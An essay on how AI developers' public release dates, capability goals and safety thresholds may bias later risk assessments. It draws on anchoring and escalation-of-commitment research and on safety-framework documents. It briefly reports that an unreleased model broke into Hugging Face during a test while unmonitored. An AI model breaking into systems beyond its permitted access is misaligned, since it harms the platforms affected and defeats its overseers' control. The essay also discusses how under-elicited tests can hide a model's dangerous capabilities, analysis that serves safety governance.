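# How public dates and safety thresholds affect later risk assessment at AI developers

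## Estimates, targets and public commitments at AI developers

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind often announce in advance when a model will come out, what their systems should be able to do by a certain year, and how capable a model would have to become before they add safeguards or stop work on it. At that point nobody knows what the model will be able to do, because developers find that out by training and testing it. The people who run the tests often already know what the company has promised. If they report that a model needs two more months of work, or that it has become dangerous enough to trigger a halt, they are also telling the company that it will miss a date or that keeping its promise will be expensive. Researchers have studied for decades how knowing about such promises changes people's assessments in IT projects and regulatory agencies. The evidence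 on AI developers is newer, and much of it comes from the companies' own documents from 2025 and 2026.

### One release, three numbers

Software engineers faced this problem earlier with delivery dates. Steve McConnell's *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation* distinguishes three terms that managers tend to confuse. An estimate is a prediction of how much time or money a project will need. A target is a result the business wants, such as having a version ready for a trade show in May. A commitment is a promise to deliver agreed features at an agreed level of quality by a certain date. A target may be unachievable even if it is mandatory, and a company can commit to more or less than it expects to deliver.

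In a hypothetical case, a developer has just trained a model and asks its testers how long safety testing will take, including fixing any problems they find. The testers estimate 20 weeks. The managers set a target of releasing the model in 10, because a competitor is about to release something similar. The company publicly commits to 12. None of the three is dishonest, or even necessarily a mistake. The executives may have picked 12 knowing that they would have to hire outside testers or leave out a feature to meet it.

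The testers expect testing to take 20 weeks, but the company has promised to finish in 12. Keeping the 20-week estimate on file lets everyone see in week six that a delay is coming and decide what to give up. If people start calling 12 weeks "the estimate", the records will no longer show the eight-week gap, even though the tests still take just as long.

People can confuse estimates, targets and commitments without noticing. McConnell said in an interview on the podcast SE Radio that keeping the terms straight stops people from making a commitment when they think they are only giving an estimate. O'Reilly's *Appendix C. Software Estimation Tips*, taken from McConnell's book, includes a tip to check whether a single-number "estimate" is really a target. In *Software effort estimation terminology*, Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2005) suspected that loose terminology contributes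 to the software industry's cost overruns, though they did not present this as a measured effect.

AI developers and the people who write about them also mix up targets and estimates. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2025) quotes him as adding, "We may totally fail at this goal," which is how people talk about a target. The Information described the same dates, as chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave them on a livestream, as a "very specific prediction" of what OpenAI expects, which would make them an estimate.

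At an AI developer, estimates also cover what a model can do and how much harm it could cause. Errors in these estimates can do more harm than a missed date. In the summer of 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model. Pachocki's explanation, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, was that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

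### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on large amounts of data, then usually applies reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on practice tasks. Staff test versions of the model along the way. Employees may use it for their own work before customers do, so OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) has separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

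A company's safety framework is a published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reports that twelve companies had one in December 2025. Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards. Nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. All twelve had provisions for changing the policy later.

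OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives representative examples of safety thresholds. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI may then release it only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. In that case OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. Some of these definitions include a number (one sign of Critical self-improvement is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time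 it took in 2024), but words like "meaningful" and "many" leave much to judgment.

Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests. For each test, they set in advance a score that would suggest the model has crossed a threshold. They compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study with outside experts or laboratory work. It considers the scores but is not bound by them, and OpenAI calls its finding a "holistic judgment". If the model has crossed the threshold, a second document, the Safeguards Report, covers the planned protections and the remaining risk. The panel makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the decision.

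The public sees part of a developer's risk assessment in the system card, the report on tests and risks published with a model, which tends to come late in the process. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), posted on 1 September, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The post gave some test results and described the safeguards as sufficient for release, but left much of the detail to the system card at launch. Astra launched two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), so outsiders could study the full case for releasing it only after the release. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which would move at least the internal assessment much earlier.

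### What it costs to go back on an announcement

Public announcements by AI developers fall roughly into release dates, dated capability goals, and thresholds with promised consequences. These types differ a lot in what a company loses by backing out.

The loss from missing a release date is mostly commercial. Customers have planned around the model, the sales team has promised it, and a rival may release one first. The loss is greater when the date is more exact. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that it planned to make Astra available "soon", after delaying parts of its development and release over the previous weeks. Another two-week delay could still be consistent with "soon", but it would miss a day named in a contract.

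Missing a dated capability goal does a company less damage, particularly if it said at the outset that it might fail. It loses credibility with investors and recruits as much as with the public. A company can also avoid a miss by deciding what counts as success. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025) quotes Altman as saying that the goal was to have an automated researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, announced that by its own measurements the company had reached its earlier goal, a research intern, on time. The post defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) specified that OpenAI had succeeded by its "own metrics".

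The same post reports that, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Someone with a stricter definition might have used this figure to argue the opposite. It fits OpenAI's definition well enough, since interns do get supervision, but OpenAI set the goal, defined it and measured it.

The main burden of a safety threshold comes from keeping the commitment. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a post of 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. It paused all Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI later reported that the computing power going to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent over the following week. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 percent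 of that drop. The company also began to monitor Astra whenever it used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of such monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the computing power being monitored. A two-week pause in some training that summer was a separate measure that followed the Hugging Face break-in.

Openly breaking a public commitment would damage a company's reputation, and in California it can now also bring a fine. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) put the maximum fine at $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, and note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. A company that spends billions on computing would probably worry less about a fine of that size than about its reputation.

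A company can also revise its commitments. OpenAI stated in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. It announced a revision on 18 August 2026, when Astra was apparently at that level. The revision may well be an improvement, since OpenAI had just learned a great deal about what such models require, but it also shows that the company could change its commitment just as the commitment began to constrain it.

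### What can bend

Two observations from the 1970s describe how a measure becomes less reliable when people depend on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, noted that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor.

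Campbell's version fits AI developers better. A score on a hacking test may track danger quite well when nobody has a stake in the result, but many people do once a high score stops a training run. Neither law indicates how large the effect is, and neither distinguishes between the places where it can occur. There are at least four: the estimator's belief, the report, the test, and the rule against which the company compares the result.

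After the company announces 12 weeks, the testers who expected 20 might look at the same evidence and sincerely come to expect 14. A rule against lying won't catch this change, because nobody is lying. Estimates can shift further in this way when the evidence is thin. Anthropic (2026) records in the public history of its safety framework that in February 2026 it found its new model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted, however, that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

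The testers might instead still expect to need 20 weeks but write "on track, with some risk", so that the report misrepresents a sound estimate. A manager can produce the same result by summarising an honest memo slightly too favourably.

A safety test can become less rigorous even when everyone reports its results honestly. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out everything a model can do. With too little of it, a dangerous model can look harmless. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. The company thought the risk of having substantially underestimated the model was low, and did not indicate that a deadline had caused the omission. But cutting elicitation work is an obvious way to save time, and readers could not tell from a table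 of scores that it had been cut.

Finally, the company can keep the result and change the requirement. In the same 2024 review, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month limit because it had used the time to improve them. It then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed work. The change looks sensible, but it also relaxed a rule soon after the company had missed it. In 2026 Anthropic made a much larger change, moving from hard thresholds towards periodic risk reports. Stelling and colleagues found that revisions had made several frameworks weaker or less specific. They pointed out that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is adapting its framework or retreating from it. Anthropic does keep such a log, which makes its changes easy to list here.

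### Why companies announce in advance anyway

Even if announcements could compromise later risk assessment, companies have good reasons to make them before test results are in. Safeguards take months to build and require many teams to work together. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, one of its stated reasons was that stronger models would need "a new level of planning and coordination across the company". Under that framework, its staff start work on safeguards as soon as a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for the formal finding. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends setting thresholds and the matching safeguards beforehand for similar reasons, so that companies can prepare for dangers before they arise and be ready to pause if the safeguards are missing.

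Accountability is the other big reason. A company that never states how much risk it will accept still accepts some, and outsiders have to guess how much from its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues argue that once a limit is stated, people can see when the company weakens it. Altman made a related case for the dated research goals, saying that being open about them was in the public interest because so much was at stake.

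A public commitment constrains a company only if it is specific and damaging to break, but those same properties give people inside the company a reason to want a particular answer from the tests. A vague commitment removes that pressure, but also most of the benefit. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. A bad test result at such a company may have no consequences, so testers have less reason to fear one.

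## How a published figure pulls later estimates towards it

Testers' estimates can drift towards a date they read in their company's announcement, even when they have nothing to fear from a bad result. Psychologists call this anchoring. People who have just seen a number give estimates closer to it than they otherwise would, even if they know the number is worthless. In the best-known demonstration, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then guessed what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25 percent among those who had seen 10 and 45 percent among those who had seen 65.

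Psychologists disagree about why a stated number pulls later estimates towards it. People may start from the number, adjust it as they think of reasons, and stop too early. Or the number may bring matching memories to mind, so that a tester who has read "8 weeks" thinks of the test rounds that went smoothly. People may also assume that whoever stated the number had a reason for it. *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen) notes that each explanation has supporting evidence and that all of them may contribute.

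A simple formula describes the result:

later estimate = published figure + k × (what the evidence says − published figure)

Here k is the share of the distance from the published figure to the evidence that the estimator covers. It is 0 if the estimator repeats the published figure and 1 if the estimator ignores it. Suppose a company has published 8 weeks for safety testing, the evidence points to 20, and k is 0.6. The testers cover 7.2 of the 12 weeks between the two figures, so they estimate 15.2 weeks. The plan is then 4.8 weeks shorter than the evidence suggests, though the testers may feel independent because they nearly doubled the published figure.

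### Experiments on software estimates

The 0.6 is only an illustration, but several experiments allow a rough calculation of k. Each has a control group that saw no number, and that group's average can serve as an estimate based on the evidence alone.

In *Anchoring and Adjustment in Software Estimation*, Aranda (2005) asked 23 people, mostly graduate students, how many months a software project would take. Everyone got the same documents except for one quotation from a manager at the client. In one version the manager guessed 2 months, in another he guessed 20, and in both he admitted that he had no experience and might be wrong. In the control version he gave no figure. The "20 months" group's estimates averaged more than twice those of the "2 months" group. The difference between the low group and the control group could easily have been chance, since the groups had only nine and six members.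 Participants also stated how far off they might be, but they didn't allow enough to make up for the anchor. The longest durations that the low group considered possible averaged 8.7 months, while the shortest that the high group considered possible averaged 12.8.

Professionals are susceptible too. *The Impact of Customer Expectation on Software Development Effort Estimates* (Jørgensen and Sjøberg, 2004) found that a customer's expectation strongly affected developers' estimates even when they knew the customer was not competent to judge. *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2008) gives figures for an experiment with this design. Some participants read that the customer thought 50 hours reasonable, others 1,000, and both groups were told not to let this influence them. The 50-hour group's average estimate was less than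 a quarter of the control group's. Most participants said afterwards that the number had not affected them at all.

In *Numerical anchors and their strong effects on software development effort estimates*, Løhre and Jørgensen (2016) studied 381 professional developers. Science Norway's *This makes us miss the mark in completion time* describes two of the tasks. Asking whether a searchable library system would take less than 10 hours halved the estimates, and asking whether a web application with maps would take less than 1,000 hours quadrupled them.

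None of these participants lost money by being wrong. In *Anchoring in Project Duration Estimation*, Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2018) therefore paid 93 people partly for the accuracy of their estimates. Participants judged comparisons between two-digit numbers until they had 400 right answers, which took about 12 to 13 minutes in the first round. Before estimating how long they would need, some had to say whether it would be more or less than 3 minutes, and others whether it would be more or less than 20.

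| Experiment | Figure shown | Estimate without it | Estimate after seeing it | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aranda, low | 2 months | 8.3 months | 6.8 months | 0.76 |
| Aranda, high | 20 months | 8.3 months | 17.4 months | 0.22 |
| Jørgensen, low | 50 hours | 456 hours | 99 hours | 0.12 |
| Jørgensen, high | 1,000 hours | 456 hours | 555 hours | 0.82 |
| Løhre and Jørgensen, low | 10 hours | 60 hours | 30 hours | 0.40 |
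| Løhre and Jørgensen, high | 1,000 hours | 40 hours | 160 hours | 0.88 |
| Lorko and colleagues, low | 3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 6.6 minutes | 0.54 |
| Lorko and colleagues, high | 20 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 14.5 minutes | 0.53 |

The values of k run from 0.12 to 0.88, too wide a range to treat k as a constant of human nature. A high k can also be misleading. The developers who saw 1,000 hours moved 88 percent of the way back to the control group's estimate of 40, but still ended up at four times that estimate because they started so far away.

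### What happens outside the laboratory

Participants in an experiment usually have little time, and often little experience with the kind of project they are estimating. To find out how much this matters, Jørgensen and Grimstad (2011), in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, paid 46 outsourcing companies in Eastern Europe and Asia to estimate the same five projects. They randomly gave each company either the original specification or an altered one. The companies received about $1,500 each on average and thought they were doing an ordinary job. They knew they would not build the systems, so they had no reason to bid low.

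One alteration added a preliminary budget worth about 100 hours of work, with a note that the client had set it without knowing the real cost. The median estimate was 724 hours with the budget and 956 without it, which makes k about 0.73. In another project, the median fell from 214 hours to 142 when the client expected to launch the system three weeks after work began. Jørgensen described both effects as significant in his 2008 presentation, but in the 2011 paper only the short deadline produced a large, statistically significant drop.

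The effects shrink outside the laboratory, though unevenly. The 50 hours in the customer experiment and the 100 hours in the field are reasonably comparable, because each was about a tenth of the control group's estimate. The laboratory figure lowered estimates by 78 percent and the field figure by 24 percent, so the effect was roughly two-thirds smaller in the field, although this compares averages with medians and the projects were different. The deadline in the field lowered estimates by 34 percent, an effect Jørgensen and Grimstad judged to be almost as large as in the laboratory.

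The short deadline lowered the estimates, which is odd. Finishing sooner usually takes a bigger team, and a bigger team spends more hours on coordination, so the estimates should have risen if they changed at all. Jørgensen suspected wishful thinking. Some companies may also have taken the three weeks as a hint that the client wanted something simple. *Human Biases in Forecasting of Work-Effort*, a separate summary of the experiment by Jørgensen and Grimstad, distinguishes information irrelevant to the work, which professionals mostly managed to disregard, from information that concerns the work but misleads. An AI developer's release date is the second kind, and testers can't disregard it because it determines when they have to finish.

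Anchoring explained only a small part of the differences between companies. Estimates for the project with the budget ranged from 240 to 3,371 hours. An AI developer that removed every anchor would still have testers who disagree widely.

### The number or the person behind it

In most of these experiments the number came from a customer or a manager, and participants may have given the answer they thought that person wanted. Shape of Code's *Estimation experiments* (2022), a sceptical blog post, argues that participants in such studies rarely know enough to give a real estimate, so they give a round number, a figure they can defend, or whatever the client seems to want. Aranda thought participants in his own experiment were unlikely to be trying to please the manager, because they read the manager's guess on paper and had nothing to gain by agreeing with it. Those conditions make a wish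 to please less likely but don't rule it out.

Lorko and colleagues ran a cleaner test, with no person for participants to please. They put their question on a computer screen and deducted money for every second by which a participant's estimate was off, up to a limit. They asked the question only before the first of three rounds, yet the two anchored groups still gave significantly different estimates in the third. When asked afterwards how long that last round had taken, participants who had started with the 3-minute question remembered 493 seconds on average, and those who had started with the 20-minute question remembered 793, although the real averages were 607 and 656. A wish to please someone seems unlikely to explain these errors in memory. The 1,000-hour question also counts against that explanation, since customers seldom hope that a small job will take six months.

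The wish to please probably adds to the effect. In *Software development estimation biases*, Aranda (2012) reviewed experiments in which Jørgensen and Grimstad hired 374 developers and measured how much weight each put on relationships and social context. Developers who gave these more weight were more influenced by misleading information and made lower estimates. This is a correlation, and Jørgensen and Grimstad offered a second explanation, that such people are less able to ignore irrelevant context.

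A manager who wants honest estimates can tell testers that nobody will hold a long estimate against them. This may remove any wish to please, but the testers still know the date, and that knowledge may still influence their estimates. Both the wish to please and the influence of a known date can affect people who had no part in making the promise, unlike self-justification, where people defend a decision they made themselves.

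### Workshops and past records

Warning people about an anchor does little to reduce its effect. Jørgensen's participants were explicitly told to disregard the customer's figure, but it still affected their estimates. *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores* describes an experiment in which researchers explained anchoring to participants and asked them to resist it. The anchors still shifted the answers to 14 of 18 questions.

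Longer training may work better. Shepperd and colleagues asked developers how many lines of code per hour they had written on their last project. They first asked a random half whether it was more than 1 line, and the other half whether it was less than 200. Of the 410 developers, 118 had just attended a workshop of two to three hours on anchoring and other biases. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers left out three countries, leaving 272 developers. Without the workshop, the median answer was 100 lines among those first asked about 200 and 10 among those first asked about 1, a tenfold gap. With the workshop, the medians were 30 and 10, a threefold gap.

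This is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers alone. The researchers randomly assigned the anchors but not workshop attendance, and the developers who attended often worked at different companies from those who didn't, some in other countries. Nobody knew the participants' actual productivity. A workshop that merely made people more modest would also have lowered the high-anchor group's answers, while the low-anchor group's answers had little room to fall. The participants also answered immediately after the training, and Shepperd and colleagues thought the benefit might well be temporary.

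Jørgensen advised keeping the misleading information away from estimators. Someone else prepares a package without it, and the estimators read what was left out only after they have written down a figure, which they may then change only for very good reasons. If the estimate is too high for the client's budget, the client should ask for fewer features rather than a lower estimate. Having a language model make the estimate may not avoid the problem, at least with older systems. *Impact of Request Formats on Effort Estimation* reports patterns resembling anchoring in GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 when they estimated software projects.

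Another remedy is reference class forecasting, in which estimators start from how long similar projects took and then consider what is special about the new one. Lorko and colleagues tested a simple version of this. They found that the average of past durations could predict the next round better than people's own estimates, with or without an anchor. The group that had seen the 3-minute question took 751 seconds on average in the first round. For the second round, its members predicted an average of 472 seconds and took 646. Using 751 as the prediction would have been off by 105 seconds, while their own prediction was off by 174. But these people were repeating the same task, so their past durations were close to an ideal reference class.

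For a new AI model, the quality of the reference class depends on the question. If the question is how long safety testing will take, the natural choice is the developer's own earlier models, with time counted from the first usable version to the release decision, including repairs. Suppose the last four took 15, 17, 20 and 24 weeks. The average is 19, close to the 20 weeks in the example above, and a forecaster can calculate it without knowing that the company has published a figure of 8 weeks. But if the company cut earlier tests short to meet earlier dates, the durations show how much time the testers got, which may be much less than they needed. The record should therefore include tests that were planned and dropped.

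To forecast what a model will be able to do, a developer could use as its reference class the jumps between successive models on the same tests, along with the errors in earlier forecasts. There are few such jumps, developers replace tests once models master them, and a model trained by a new method may not belong in the class. To estimate danger, a developer could count how often its testers placed a model below a threshold and later evidence placed it above. A broader record of developers' judgments about their models would include OpenAI's underestimate before the Hugging Face break-in. It would also need to include the cases in which testers were right, because otherwise the error rate would look too high. There is no such record for catastrophes caused by AI models, so their probability remains a matter of judgment.

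### From weeks to danger

All the experiments on software estimates concern time, effort or productivity. None tested judgements of how dangerous an AI model is, so their effect sizes should not be applied to that question.

There are some reasons to expect the same tendency in estimates of danger, however. Researchers have also found anchoring in judgments of quality. *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (2022) reports a large effect on how easy people find a piece of code to understand. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* mentions an earlier study that found anchoring in estimates of the probability of nuclear war. In *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects*, Lee and Morewedge (2022) found across 11 experiments with 3,552 adults that anchors have more influence where people's judgments are noisier, meaning more scattered.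 Estimates of danger are probably noisier than estimates of working time. They also get less correction, because everyone can see after 15 weeks whether testing has finished, whereas a model that causes no disaster may still have been dangerous.

In the evidence from consumer prices, anchors stopped working once people made real decisions. The same might be true of safety testers, who also make real decisions. But Lorko's participants had money at stake, and the anchors still affected them. The difference may be that shoppers know what a product is worth to them, whereas nobody knows in advance how long an unfamiliar task will take or what a new model could do if misused.

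Anchoring matters in a safety assessment when people interpret test results, for example when they judge how much further the model would get with better prompting, or how much it would really help a novice. Much of the assessment leaves no room for anchoring, because a computer scores the automated tests and a published figure doesn't change the scores.

The effect also depends on which number testers anchor on. Suppose they rate a model's ability in some dangerous field from 0 to 100, the threshold is 50, and the evidence supports a rating of 60. If they anchor on the threshold with k at 0.6, they arrive at 56. The margin shrinks, but the rating stays above the threshold, because the formula always puts an estimate on the same side of the anchor as the evidence. If they anchor on the previous model's published rating of 30, they arrive at 48, and a model that has crossed the threshold appears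 to be just below it. A developer could keep a planned release date from its testers, at least for a while, but they will almost certainly know how the previous model did.

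## Why people who made a commitment stand by it after bad news

Anchoring can affect anyone who has read a published figure. The executive who published it may also be reluctant to give it up, because that would mean admitting a mistake. This reluctance can lead to what psychologists call escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a chosen course after evidence that it is failing. Psychologists have mostly studied how people spend money after a bad result, so applying their findings to how people interpret a safety test requires extrapolation.

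### Staw's experiment

Barry Staw, an American researcher on organisations, started this line of work in 1976 with an experiment on 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois. The students decided whether a fictitious company should give $10 million for research and development to its consumer products division or its industrial products division. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reprinted the sales and earnings figures from Staw's materials. Over ten years both divisions had gone from earning about $15 million a year to a small loss, so neither was an obvious choice.

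Staw had half the students make this first decision themselves, while the others read that another financial officer had made it. The story then jumped ahead five years. Some students read that the division with the extra money had returned to a small profit while the other one sank further, and the rest read the reverse. All of them then had $20 million to divide between the divisions, and Staw measured how much went to the one that had received the first $10 million.

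In Staw's study, students who had chosen a division and then seen it do badly gave it 64.8 percent of the new money, or about $13.0 million. Those who had seen it do well gave it 46.0 percent, or $9.2 million. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) lists test statistics for Staw's study that allow a rough estimate of the averages for students who had inherited the decision. If the four groups were equal in size, these students gave about $9.4 million after bad results and $8.4 million after good ones. Bad news therefore raised the sum by almost $4 million among students who had chosen the division, but by only about $1 million among those who hadn't.

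The experiment doesn't show that anyone made a mistake. Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that the students had too little information to work out which division would earn more from the new money, and could reasonably have backed either. Students who had chosen the troubled division themselves gave it much more than other students did. Its need for money doesn't explain this difference, because it would have needed the money just as much if somebody else had chosen it.

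### Competing explanations

Staw explained his result by self-justification. People like to think of themselves as competent, and if another $13 million turns the division around, they can conclude that their first choice was right. This explanation predicts that people persist most when they made the decision themselves and it went badly. It also predicts that they do this even when nobody is watching, because they are trying to convince themselves.

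Another explanation is the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to treat money already spent as a reason to spend more. It predicts that persistence grows with the amount spent, regardless of who spent it. All of Staw's groups started from the same $10 million, so sunk costs alone can't explain the differences between them.

In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and take more risk to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. Suppose a project has lost $10 million, and the manager can either stop or spend another $5 million for a one-in-four chance of recovering all $15 million. Continuing leads to an average loss of $11.25 million, which is worse than stopping, but it is the only option that could avoid a loss. The theory predicts that people are especially likely to persist after bad results, and that a successor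 who counts gains and losses from their first day in the job will find it easier to stop, because they haven't lost anything yet.

People may also persist because they are nearly finished. In a scenario that researchers often use, a company has completed 90 percent of a product when a competitor launches a better one. People are more willing to continue in this case than when the company has not yet spent anything, when most reject the investment. The difference could be a sunk-cost effect, or it could arise because the product is nearly finished. An AI developer that has trained a model and completed most of its safety tests has likewise spent a lot of money and has little left to do.

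The remaining explanation is that people persist to protect their reputation. This effect should depend on who is watching and what those people know.

Researchers have tested the psychological explanations far more than the social one. Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles reviewed more than 160 studies for a 2012 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of past results. They found strong evidence that escalation is associated with money and time already spent. They also criticized researchers for concentrating on projects and psychology "at the expense of social and structural factors", according to *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021). A meta-analysis can overstate an effect if researchers publish their successes more often than their failures, and several published studies have since failed to repeat Staw's result.

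### Attempts to repeat the result

Armstrong and colleagues ran one of the earlier tests, using Staw's case materials. They changed the decision from research spending to advertising or product design, and all 365 participants made the first choice themselves. Across seven comparisons, participants gave their first choice an average of 54.1 percent of the new money after bad results and 55.2 percent after good ones. In five of the seven, the difference was in the opposite direction from Staw's finding. Armstrong and colleagues also cite an earlier replication by Singer and Singer, who used the original research-spending decision. Their 96 participants gave the failing project 46 percent, compared with 64.8 percent in Staw's experiment.

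These tests left out people who had inherited the decision, so they cannot show whether responsibility matters. Dhanda and colleagues repeated the full design with 400 people recruited online. The table shows the average amount, in millions of dollars out of 20, that participants gave to the previously funded division.

| Who made the first decision | Staw, bad results | Staw, good results | Dhanda and colleagues, bad results | Dhanda and colleagues, good results |
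|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 13.0 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 11.5 |
| Someone else | about 9.4 | about 8.4 | 7.0 | 9.0 |

Responsibility had an overall effect of 0.41 standard deviations, close to the 0.49 found in the original 1976 study. This means that about 61 percent of the time, a randomly chosen person who made the first decision would give more than one who inherited it. If responsibility had no effect, the figure would be 50 percent.

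However, people gave less to a division that had done badly, whether or not they had chosen it. Those who had chosen it gave it $8.4 million on average, which is less than half of the money, so they were moving funds away from their own failing choice, though less than people who had inherited it. Responsibility also made a larger difference after good results ($2.5 million) than after bad ones ($1.4 million), although this gap could easily be chance. If self-justification were the explanation, responsibility should matter more after bad results, because people have no need to defend a choice that succeeded.

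A simpler possible explanation is that people who stand by their decision still believe the reasons they had for making it. People who chose a division presumably thought it the better one, while many of those who inherited the choice would have picked the other. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey proposed in 2009 that such a preference might account for the effect of responsibility.

Other replications found even less of an effect. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, writing in Economics and Business Review (2021), translated Staw's materials into Polish and analysed the answers of 365 people. Participants put more money into the successful project, and it made practically no difference who had chosen it. Staw had asked students who made the first decision to justify it briefly in writing, but Białek and colleagues left this out because they thought it would confuse the comparison. If writing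 down reasons is part of what commits people, the omission could have weakened the effect, and an executive who has explained a release date in a public post might be more committed to it. Dhanda and colleagues also failed to replicate the result of a different experiment by Wong and Kwong, about a $10 bet on whether a bus would come soon. Personal responsibility for the bet did not make their 568 participants more willing to continue it.

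Some results are less negative. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a replication database, lists a mixed result from 2022 alongside the failed Polish replication. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, tested Staw's idea with the standard methods of experimental economics. Participants reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the investment themselves.

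Experience with similar decisions might also matter. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) studied people from a single working organisation who made decisions about selling expenses. Armstrong and colleagues report that the study found no escalation, and that Dunegan's team suspected this was because the participants were used to such decisions. Executives at AI developers are used to launching products but have little experience of deciding whether a model is too dangerous to launch.

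Together, these experiments give fairly weak support to the claim that bad news makes people invest more, and somewhat stronger support to the more modest claim that people who made a decision give it up less readily than people who inherited it.

### When persisting pays

Economists also object that a manager who continues a failing project may be acting sensibly for themselves, even while harming the company. Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut argued in 1989 that escalation can be explained by managers' reputations and by information that only the managers have. A manager who changes course lets everyone infer that the first decision was poor, and perhaps that the manager isn't very good, while carrying on keeps this hidden for the time being.

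Suppose that continuing a project would cost the company $10 million more than stopping it, and the manager's pay would fall by 1 percent of that, or $100,000. Stopping would reveal the manager's mistake and reduce their future earnings by $300,000. If the manager continues, there is a 50 percent chance that the mistake never comes out, so the expected loss of future earnings is $150,000. Continuing therefore costs the manager $250,000 on average, compared with $300,000 for stopping, so the manager continues even without any self-deception.

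For this to work, other people must think less of someone who changes course, and experiments suggest that they do. Dorison and colleagues gave participants the scenario of the nearly finished product. Participants judged the chief executive who finished it anyway to be more honest and better-intentioned than the one who stopped, by about 0.4 standard deviations. In a second experiment, participants could send money to a person who had faced the same choice, and they sent 29 percent more to people who had persisted than to people who had stopped.

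The 1989 argument, however, is mainly about looking competent. On that trait, the executive who persisted gained less than half as much, and the difference could have been due to chance. A doctoral dissertation, Umphres (2020), did find that observers rated people who persisted as more competent. The pattern reversed when there had been no earlier investment, so observers weren't simply rewarding boldness.

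If people persist to impress others, they should do it more when others can see them. Dorison and colleagues tested this on 1,589 people. Some read that another participant would see their choice and might send them more or less money because of it, and others read that their choice would stay private. The odds of persisting were 1.05 times as high in public (95 percent confidence interval 0.84 to 1.32). Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have internalised how others would judge them, and so behave in private as if someone were watching. Reputation could then still explain why people persist, but that explanation would be very hard to distinguish from self-justification.

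This experiment varied whether others saw the decision to persist, but not whether the original commitment was public. The latter matters more for a company that has announced a release date. The stakes in the experiment, a few cents from a stranger, are also a poor proxy for an executive's career.

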